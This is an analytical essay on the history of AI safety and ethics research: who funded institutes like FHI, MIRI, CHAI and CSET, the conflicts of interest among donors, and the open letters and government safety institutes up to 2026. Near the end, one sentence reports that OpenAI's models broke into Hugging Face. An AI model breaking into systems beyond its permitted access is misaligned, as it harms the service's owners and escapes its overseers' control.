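In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, paid for work on both present harm and the far future when it gave Cambridge £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* described the centre's subject as the opportunities and challenges of AI "both short and long term". The introduction to Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, published on FLI's website, mentioned only the long term, probably because that was what FLI's readers cared about.

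Huw Price, a co-founder of CSER, directed the new centre, and the philosopher Stephen Cave became its executive director. Bostrom led its Oxford branch, Russell its Berkeley branch, and the roboticist Murray Shanahan its branch at Imperial College London. Futurism quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER as saying that CFI would put CSER's concerns about high-level AI "in a broader context", including autonomous weapons and the responsible development of technology.

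When the centre opened on 19 October 2016, its guests expressed both concerns. Hawking said that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who had studied AI for decades, said that AI's limitations "present grave dangers given uncritical use", according to the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. CFI later ran programmes on subjects ranging from trust in AI to animal intelligence. Here, interest in the far future clearly brought in money that also paid for work on present problems, but this is only one case, and CSER's founders had unusual credibility with British funders.

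Baum called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists", but thought a more useful division was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it to benefit society. That would put Crawford and Bostrom on the same side. He suggested that presentists and futurists could work together on persuading more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, on technical research that applies to both weak and powerful systems, such as the problems listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and on training officials and lawyers who understand AI. He advised starting with near-term issues because researchers and governments already cared about them.

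Baum's tasks are sensible, but he underrated the disagreement that would remain. He noticed that both sides appeal to equality. People who oppose racist software think that all people count equally. Someone who extends this principle to future people, and thinks there could be vastly more of them, may conclude that racist software matters little by comparison. So two people can agree on every fact about AI and still divide a budget differently.

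Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the split was a mistake and that each camp could help the other. In their view, people worried about the long term should care about present policy because rules and collaborations that begin now could affect how later systems turn out, and people worried about the short term could use the other camp's forecasting and work on contingencies. The first argument gives a longtermist a strong reason to join a campaign for rules on automated decisions, but a forecast of AGI would be little help to a lawyer defending someone like Eric Loomis.

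### Four disagreements behind one label

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels themselves. Carina Prunkl worked at FHI and Jess Whittlestone at CFI. They found that writers used "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things:

- capabilities: whether to study present AI systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether to study effects on society now or far into the future
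- certainty: whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones
- extremity: whether to study harm of every size or only the largest

Each is a matter of degree, and a researcher can be at opposite ends of two scales. For example, injustice caused by software already in use could last for generations, so it involves both present capabilities and long-term impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected this combination because neither camp claimed it. The labels also led people to misread each other, as Etzioni did when he cited his poll against Bostrom. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men really disagreed about whether work on superintelligence was important and feasible yet.

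Their four scales are easier to understand through an example they did not use, the use of face recognition by the police.

| Worry | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrest the wrong person after a false match | Present | Immediate | High: tests have measured the error rates | One person at a time |
| People avoid protests because cameras can identify them | Present | Over years | Moderate: plausible but hard to measure | A city or a country |
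| A government combines it with far better AI to make a dictatorship permanent | Much more advanced | Centuries or longer | Low | Possibly everyone |

False arrests and people staying away from protests for fear of being identified are both usually called near-term problems, but they need opposite remedies. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, in January 2020 after a program wrongly matched his face to a shoplifter's. A more accurate program would probably have spared him, but it would also identify protesters more reliably, and Buolamwini worried about surveillance too. Someone who fears permanent dictatorship has a reason to agree with her about limiting surveillance, although that fear is usually classed as a long-term concern and hers as a near-term one. An engineer who only wants to reduce the error rate would also be classed as near-term, but might disagree with her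 about whether the police should have the program at all.

*Bridging the gap*, a later paper on AI policy, proposed that the two communities use the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. Limits on face recognition would suit this approach, since Buolamwini and a longtermist could support the same law for different reasons. The approach would be less help to a foundation with one grant to give, which would still have to decide whether it mattered more to work on well-understood problems or on the most extreme ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought much of the divide came from this tension.

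## Who paid, and whether the money set the agenda

In the 2010s, a few donors made most of the funding decisions for research on advanced AI, and technology companies made many of them for research on AI ethics. A foundation that chooses between funding work on AI's role in false arrests and its role in permanent dictatorship also decides which researchers will have jobs. Critics argue that the donors also decided what the researchers would conclude.

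### The sums

In December 2010 Peter Thiel invited wealthy people in Silicon Valley to hear from eight unusual organisations, including the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. He offered to match each guest's gifts, up to $1,000 per organisation. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* put the audience at about 200, so the institute could have received at most about $200,000 from him that evening. MIRI announced that Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched $125,000 in gifts from other people that winter towards the institute's work in 2011. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation among its donors of at least $500,000.

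Much larger sums came after 2015, mostly from Open Philanthropy. It grew out of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its money through their foundation, Good Ventures.

| Donor | Recipient | Year | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Singularity Institute (MIRI) | 2011 | $125,000 |
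| Oxford Martin School | FHI | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School | FHI | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, an insurer | FHI | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| FLI, from Elon Musk's gift | FHI researchers | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy | CHAI | 2016 | $5.56 million |
| Open Philanthropy | MIRI | 2016, 2017, 2019 | $0.5 million, $3.75 million, $2.65 million |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million |
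| Open Philanthropy | FHI | 2017, 2018 | £1.6 million, £13.3 million |
| Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | 2019 | $55 million |
| Open Philanthropy | CHAI | 2021 | $11.96 million |
| Open Philanthropy | CSET | 2021 | $46.92 million, in two grants |
| K&L Gates, a law firm | Carnegie Mellon University, for AI ethics | 2016 | $10 million |
| Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, Reid Hoffman and others | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | 2017 | $27 million |
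| Facebook | Technical University of Munich, Institute for Ethics in AI | 2019 | $7.5 million |
| IBM | University of Notre Dame, Technology Ethics Lab | 2020 | $20 million |

Companies don't publish their donations in one place, so the list of ethics gifts is certainly incomplete, and the two halves of the table don't show which field had more money. Open Philanthropy gave more to CSET than to FHI, CHAI, MIRI and OpenAI together. CSET is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that advises the US government on technology and national security.

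### The Future of Humanity Institute before and after the large grants

FHI is the best case for studying the effect of money because its funding changed abruptly and its staff recorded what they worked on. Sandberg writes that between 2005 and 2016 about 60% of its money came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. His figures for these three sources total about £4.2 million. They leave out European Union money for a project on human enhancement, and apparently also a €2 million European Research Council award and FLI's grants from Musk's gift. Open Philanthropy's two grants totalled £14.9 million, more than three times what the three main sources gave over those eleven years.

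The early donors influenced FHI's work quite directly. The enhancement project, from 2006 to 2008, required papers on how drugs and devices might improve thinking, and FHI wrote them while spending the rest of its time on the questions it cared about. One of its staff complained on *LessWrong* that a shortage of private money forced them to chase academic funding and do less relevant work. Later, Amlin wanted to know whether an error in the few catastrophe models that insurers all relied on could bring down many firms at once. FHI produced a method for scoring this risk in 2015, then handed the subject to other researchers because it was not a natural fit.

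Open Philanthropy's grants do not explain FHI's turn to AI, which was under way by January 2011, six years before the first grant. By October 2016 the institute said on its website that it chose questions that were important, "unduly neglected" and possible to make progress on. Effective altruists choose causes by nearly the same test, but Toby Ord had helped to found effective altruism while he was at FHI, so the institute didn't have to borrow the test from a donor. A critic could answer that applicants often adapt to a funder before the money arrives, and Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority earlier in 2016.

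After 2017, FHI changed mostly by growing. It set up the governance programme and the Research Scholars Programme, and began to fund doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. It still studied unusual questions, such as why nobody has found signs of extraterrestrial life. But the governance programme grew so large that a much bigger share of FHI's people worked on AI than before.

Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million had less effect on FHI than one might expect from its size. The Faculty of Philosophy limited hiring, which Open Philanthropy could not override, so a large part of the money went unspent.

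### Grants with reservations

Open Philanthropy sometimes funded people whose methods it doubted. In 2016 it granted MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. It had arranged reviews of five results that MIRI considered among its best, all on the mathematics of idealised agents. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)*, a summary of the decision, says that Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought this work had limited potential compared with other safety research. They agreed that it was unlikely to help if deep learning led within twenty years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because MIRI had described the problem early and had drawn other people into working on it.

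MIRI did not take up the research that the advisers preferred, and its grants grew. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support (2017)* announced $3.75 million over three years. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* reported another $2.65 million in February 2019, this time from the Committee for Effective Altruism Support. By then MIRI had stopped publishing most of its results, so reviewers could no longer read its latest work as they had in 2016. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Open Philanthropy's lifetime total as $15.9 million, nearly three times that of the next donor.

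These grants are good evidence that Open Philanthropy did not dictate MIRI's research. They also suggest that Open Philanthropy cared a great deal about whether an organisation shared its worries, since few grant-makers would increase support for research their own advisers had judged unpromising.

Open Philanthropy openly sought influence over OpenAI. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that when OpenAI asked for money for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed $30 million over three years for any purpose, with Karnofsky joining the board and overseeing safety and governance jointly with another director. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that only tried to reduce risks.

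In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the blogger Ben Hoffman criticised the price of the seat. He also rejected the explanation that Open Philanthropy simply needed somewhere to spend $30 million on AI, because it contradicted the donor's own account. Open Philanthropy planned to check whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, which outsiders can't easily judge. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI published its Charter and when it created its for-profit company, but he may have supported both decisions.

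The CSET grant had a clearer policy aim. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) criticized national security officials for often focusing too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and may encourage an arms race. Open Philanthropy expected Jason Matheny, who had directed the US intelligence community's research agency, to give them better advice. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too soon and cause premature regulation. That worry is evidence against the view that donors concerned about extinction simply paid for campaigns to regulate AI.

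### The same people in several places

Donors, grantees and company directors were often the same people, or had recently worked for one another.

| Person | Gave or advised on money | Other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Gave to MIRI; invested in DeepMind and Anthropic | Co-founder of CSER and FLI |
| Elon Musk | Gave to FLI and OpenAI; invested in DeepMind | Co-chair of OpenAI; adviser to FLI |
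| Holden Karnofsky | Led Open Philanthropy | Director of OpenAI, 2017–2021 |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy | Former head of MIRI |
| Dario Amodei | Advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions | OpenAI researcher; board member of the Partnership on AI; co-founder of Anthropic |
| Helen Toner | Analyst at Open Philanthropy | Affiliate of FHI's governance programme; founding member of CSET; director of OpenAI, 2021–2023 |
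| Stuart Russell | Received grants from Open Philanthropy, FLI and the Leverhulme Trust | Founder of CHAI; head of CFI's Berkeley branch; adviser to FLI |
| Eric Horvitz | Paid for the One Hundred Year Study | Chair of the 2009 AAAI panel; co-chair of the Partnership on AI |
| Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn | Gave to OpenAI and the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | Director of Microsoft, and of OpenAI from 2018 |

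Tallinn, Musk and Russell also signed the general letter and the weapons letter of 2015, and the weapons pledge of 2018. Matheny had worked at FHI before joining the government. Muehlhauser announced the CSET grant in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019).

Some of the ties were personal. When Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers who advised it, Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This was a problem even if everyone acted in good faith, because Karnofsky, who joined OpenAI's board to oversee its safety work, was about to become the brother-in-law of one of its leading researchers.

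Few later grants came with such details. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the organization generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees in August 2017, and removed most of the older disclosures, to protect people's privacy. Any list of these ties is therefore incomplete, and the undisclosed ones may be more or less embarrassing than those still public.

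The table also makes the field look more close-knit than it was, because it includes people who held several positions and leaves out the many who held one. A fair measure would count the ties of everyone who worked at the institutes and compare them with those in a field of similar size, such as research on nuclear arms control in the 1960s.

### Four critical studies

In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argued that effective altruists, longtermists and people worried about existential risk had merged into one epistemic community, which grows by producing both knowledge and recruits. They studied its online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a campus group, get career advice from an organisation with the same outlook, join an AI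 company, and then post research on the forums that the next students read. A few donors paid for many of these steps. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, set up with the fortune of the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, committed more than $100 million to effective altruist and longtermist causes within months, before his company went bankrupt.

This approach explains well how beliefs spread and why people who hold them keep meeting one another, but it cannot show that the beliefs are false or that the money produced them. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to study parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth. Most academic fields have student societies, prizes and career advice, so the team's evidence doesn't establish that AI safety reinforces itself more than other fields do.

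In their 2024 article "The TESCREAL bundle", Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that seven movements overlap in their members and wealthy backers: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials form the acronym. They also argued that the attempt to build AGI inherits the aim of perfecting humanity from early twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children, though he thought other developments would overtake this slow process.

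Gebru and Torres's "The TESCREAL Bundle" gives good evidence that the ideologies it groups together descend from eugenics, but an idea's ancestry doesn't determine what people use it for now. The group also includes people with opposite aims. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and Sam Altman wants to build it. The paper is more persuasive when it argues that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, an argument that doesn't depend on the link to eugenics.

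Rodrigo Ochigame's 2019 article in *The Intercept* dealt with company money in AI ethics and made the accusation of ethics washing. Ochigame had worked for Joichi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab. The lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center were the main institutions behind the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund. Ochigame relied on his own experience and on emails, which can reveal motives that don't appear in published papers. But he saw only one laboratory, and he had left it unhappy with its leadership. Ito resigned that September because he had concealed donations from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ito had also been a trustee of the Knight Foundation, one of the Fund's donors, so overlapping positions were not unique to AI safety.

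"The Grey Hoodie Project" (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined the funding of AI professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of those whose funding sources could be established had taken money from large technology companies. The paper compared this with the tobacco industry, which paid for research to look responsible and to influence which questions scientists asked.

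The count measures how common the ties are, not whether they changed anyone's conclusions. Some researchers with company ties were very critical. Kate Crawford worked at Microsoft while AI Now was calling for strict limits on face recognition, which Microsoft sold. Microsoft's gift did not stop Data & Society from studying corporate power. Google's treatment of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell is better evidence of interference, but Google was their employer. A company that funds a professor can decline to renew her grant, but it can't dismiss her or order her to withdraw a paper.

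### What the institutes' defenders answer

People who took the money often say that nobody else would have paid. Sandberg points out that academic funders prefer subjects with a track record and a clear discipline, and that FHI had neither when it began. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* stated that it knew of no other funder who would consider giving CHAI a substantial sum soon, and that Russell would not announce a centre without such funding.

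The same page weakens the claim a little, because it shows that Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the answer because such grants are very competitive. So other funders would probably have supported some of the work, but more slowly and on a smaller scale. Open Philanthropy gave even odds that within two years the centre would be spending $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records that Open Philanthropy more than doubled its support in 2021.

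Defenders also say that donors followed researchers, and the dates mostly support them. Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays before he gave MIRI anything. Russell had proposed inverse reinforcement learning 18 years before Open Philanthropy paid for a centre to study it. Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, but by 2016 researchers had largely brought him round to its view that advanced AI was dangerous. Thiel later lost interest in MIRI as it grew gloomier about technology, but MIRI kept its views.

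A third answer is that small fields are always close-knit. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that academics in other subjects also marry one another, and that few people worked on AI safety during its first decade. This explains why the same names recur, but a grant-maker judging an organisation run by friends still has a conflict of interest.

### The distance from universities

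Since late 2025, the debate has shifted from who funds AI safety to who checks it. Most people in the field now work at companies and non-profits. Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI, according to Transformer, a publication that gets most of its funding from the same donor. Applications to MATS, a donor-funded programme that trains safety researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years.

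Researchers left universities partly because universities can't afford the computing power, and partly because many academics regarded the subject as close to a religion until recently. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years elsewhere. Many researchers post their results on *LessWrong* instead, where colleagues respond within days. But most of them already share the author's assumptions, and some academics regard the forum as a place for overconfident amateurs. Transformer also quotes a group of researchers who fear that studies of scheming by AI systems will repeat the mistakes of scientists in the 1970s who hoped that apes could learn language and read too much into their gestures.

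To gauge how much checking takes place, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University read ten alignment papers for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers in the sample, the true share of alignment papers that cite such checks could be as high as 28%. Nine did openly discuss their limitations.

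The result should worry the field, though it is preliminary. Navaie coded the papers alone and is still collecting a larger sample with a second coder. His measure also misses the most common kind of replication, because a paper can't cite one done after it was published. For comparison, he would need to code ordinary machine-learning papers, which may do no better.

Moving the work back into universities would change who checks it more than who pays for it. The two Abdallas found company money throughout computer science departments, and CSET is part of Georgetown but depends on outside funders, as it acknowledged when its total funding passed $100 million. Universities also impose their own agenda. Sandberg says FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy.

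### Separating influence from shared belief

Suppose that 20 of 100 researchers already fear advanced AI and a donor gives grants to exactly those 20. Every grantee then agrees with the donor and nobody else does, although the grants have changed no one's mind. The grants may still change the field, because if half of the other 80 researchers leave for lack of funding, the share who fear advanced AI rises from 20% to a third. Critics usually describe corruption, in which funding changes researchers' views, when the evidence fits selection, in which funding goes to researchers who already hold those views and helps them stay in the field.

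Research on tobacco shows that even a strong correlation between funding and conclusions doesn't prove that the money changed the conclusions. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, compared with 10 of the other 75. This difference could have arisen if the companies had chosen scientists who already doubted the danger. Historians could show more only because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal documents. Nobody has compared conclusions by funder in AI safety, where it would be harder because almost every author has the same few donors.

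Three comparisons would tell the two effects apart better.

| Comparison | If money changes researchers' views | If donors choose people who already agree |
|---|---|---|
| The same person's papers before and after a first grant | Conclusions move towards the donor's | Conclusions stay the same |
| Applicants who narrowly won and narrowly lost | Only the winners move towards the donor's view | Both groups keep their views, but fewer losers stay in the field |
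| Grantees who lost a donor for unrelated reasons | Some drift away from the donor's view | They keep their views and look for other money |

FHI's staff seem to have held much the same views before and after 2017, though this is only a rough before-and-after comparison. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 could serve for the last comparison, since its grantees lost their money because of fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange, not because of anything they had written. Comparing winners and losers requires records that only donors hold. With a list of the finalists FLI turned down in its 2015 competition, someone could find out what they worked on afterwards.

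## What the institutes, letters and books changed

The people who founded the safety institutes, organised the letters and wrote the books wanted more researchers to study the dangers of AI, more of the public to take them seriously, and companies and governments to act on them. All of this has happened to some extent. Critics say the warnings also sped up the race to build advanced AI, which few of these people wanted. All four effects are hard to measure because ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, would have drawn researchers, voters and ministers to the subject even without Bostrom's book.

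### More researchers

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a 2022 post on an effective altruism forum, put the field at about 300 full-time workers in technical research and 100 in other work, such as policy. An update in September 2025 raised these figures to about 600 and 500. For the update, the author used Google and an AI research tool to look for organisations, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each worked on safety.

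Readers who worked at the institutes corrected the estimates in both directions. A researcher at CHAI estimated its technical staff at 18 rather than 10. One at CFI thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on advanced AI, since the centre also studies ethics and the humanities. The list counts Apart Research twice, and leaves out many Chinese institutes and academics who study safety under another name. So the total is a rough count of people at organisations that the author recognised as part of the field.

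The 2022 post came out about two months before ChatGPT, so its forecast gives a simple test of how much ChatGPT mattered. Based on earlier growth, the forecast was that technical safety research would employ 484 people by 2025, about 60% more than in 2022. The count in the update was 620. If the old trend would otherwise have continued, ChatGPT accounts for the other 136 people. Even that may be too many, because some of them probably worked in groups that existed in 2022 but that the first post had missed. The institutes can't be credited with all of the earlier growth either, because it was slow until about 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that impressed many researchers long before the public had heard of it.

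The founding dates in the list support the same conclusion. About 380 of the 620 technical workers were at organisations that opened by the end of 2022, though many must have joined later. Only about 120 of the 1,100 people counted worked at the institutes of the 2010s (CHAI, CFI, CSER, FLI, AI Now, CSET and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of FHI). If the institutes caused much of the growth, they did it by persuading and training people who then worked elsewhere, and a count of staff can't show that.

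ChatGPT's effect is easier to see in policy work. About 40% of the people in the non-technical half of the list were at organisations founded in 2023 or later. The largest employer was the European Union's AI Office, with about 50 people.

Spending is harder to add up, because donors, companies and governments report it differently. FLI's 2015 grant competition distributed about $7.2 million. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) report in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* that the British government alone has set aside £100 million until 2030 for its institute.

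### From research to slowing down

| Date | Published by | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | FLI | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Over 11,000 |
| March 2023 | FLI | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000 |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Hundreds at launch |
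| October 2025 | FLI | A ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public wants it | Over 700 at launch, later over 50,000 |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies | US support for an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development | 1,134 at launch, 1,324 within days |

Companies could sign the 2015 letter without changing their plans. FLI published another letter in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, that asked every laboratory to stop training any stronger model. Bengio, Russell, Musk and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed it. Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little. Gebru thought it encouraged a science-fiction view of AI and distracted from present harm, and Reid Hoffman called it virtue signalling.

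No laboratory announced a pause. Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but that was OpenAI's plan before the letter. Musk started a rival AI company the same year. A year after the letter, FLI itself pointed to the companies' vast investments in training larger systems.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested one sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. The statement proposed no particular action, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with more than 100 AI professors.

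Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, signed it too. Their signatures are better evidence that the profession had changed than the 2015 signatures are, because this text mentions extinction. But it may not have been the institutes that persuaded them. Horvitz had just co-written a paper on early experiments with GPT-4, which he and his Microsoft colleagues saw before the public did. He had also wanted research on loss of control since 2014, so signing was a smaller step for him than it looks.

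FLI's next statement went much further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is dated March 2026, but AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025. Signatories included Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

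Tegmark said at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but FLI's own poll doesn't support this. It found that 5% of Americans supported the current, unregulated development of AI, and Tegmark counted everyone else as opposed to the race. The finding closest to his claim was that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Russell played the statement down, saying it was not a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense", although its text calls for a prohibition.

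The fifth text, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. It says that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

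SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quoted a comparison with staff numbers on LinkedIn, in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, including DeepMind. Anthropic therefore supplied nearly half of the names, although it is much the smallest of the three.

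The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause". Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was far too soft. It opens by saying that a better future with AI is "not guaranteed", but by his account experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or over 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, it would close at once.

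FLI's two strictest requests, in 2023 and 2025, drew many famous people but committed none of the leading companies to anything. The 2026 letter asks for less than either, but it comes from people who would have to do the slowing down. Its organisers made the same compromise as Tegmark in 2015, when he kept the wording mild enough for sceptics. By 2026, though, a mild request meant preparing to slow the whole industry down, whereas in 2015 it had meant research.

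OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A few months earlier, TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* described a letter from nearly a thousand employees who wanted their companies to resist the Pentagon's terms for military AI. Google and OpenAI accepted similar terms anyway. The employees who signed the July letter were mostly asking the government for something their employers also wanted, so that letter is better evidence of the industry's fears than of its employees' power.

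OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and the news probably brought in more signatures and press attention than any book did. The organisers' main worry, automated AI research, was older. Anthropic had called in June for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause.

In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) tentatively proposed American rules that could come before any international agreement. In September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) reported that major developers backed him and that policymakers were divided.

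### What the public worries about

Americans have become uneasy about AI. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polls in which 67% say AI is advancing too quickly, 2% say too slowly, and four in five want safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the large Democratic victory in the November 2026 congressional elections.

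Fear of extinction does not seem to be the main reason for this unease. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, below jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The public's concerns are closer to AI Now's than to Bostrom's, but that doesn't mean AI Now persuaded anyone, since ChatGPT gave people a reason to worry about their jobs whether or not they had read a report.

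The warnings may have had a more dangerous effect on a few people. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. He had posted in a forum run by the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. *Transformer* argued that researchers had raised the alarm without building a political movement that frightened people could act through. One arrest is little evidence for that, and most people who believe the warnings sign letters or go to small protests.

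### Governments and their safety institutes

The influence of the 2010s institutes on government is easiest to trace in Britain. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million to help the country "build and adopt" safe AI. According to Araujo and colleagues, it became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. The taskforce began partly as industrial policy, but by November its job was to test dangerous models.

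The extinction statement came out between the first two of those dates. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, shared it and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had signed FLI's pause letter in March, to run the taskforce. Jade Leung, who became the institute's chief technology officer, had worked in FHI's governance team. Paul Christiano, who had once advised Open Philanthropy, became head of safety at the American institute in 2024.

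The government might not have acted without ChatGPT. FHI's ideas had already reached Downing Street under Boris Johnson, yet no British government set up a body to test AI models until ChatGPT had been out for a year. It seems most likely that ChatGPT created the demand, and that the older institutes and their networks had trained some of the few people who could meet it. Araujo and colleagues treat the question of why the government institutes emerged as outside the scope of their brief.

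The British, American and Japanese institutes test advanced models for misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but have no regulatory power. Some analysts complain that they neglect fairness and bias, or that they are too close to the companies they test. Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

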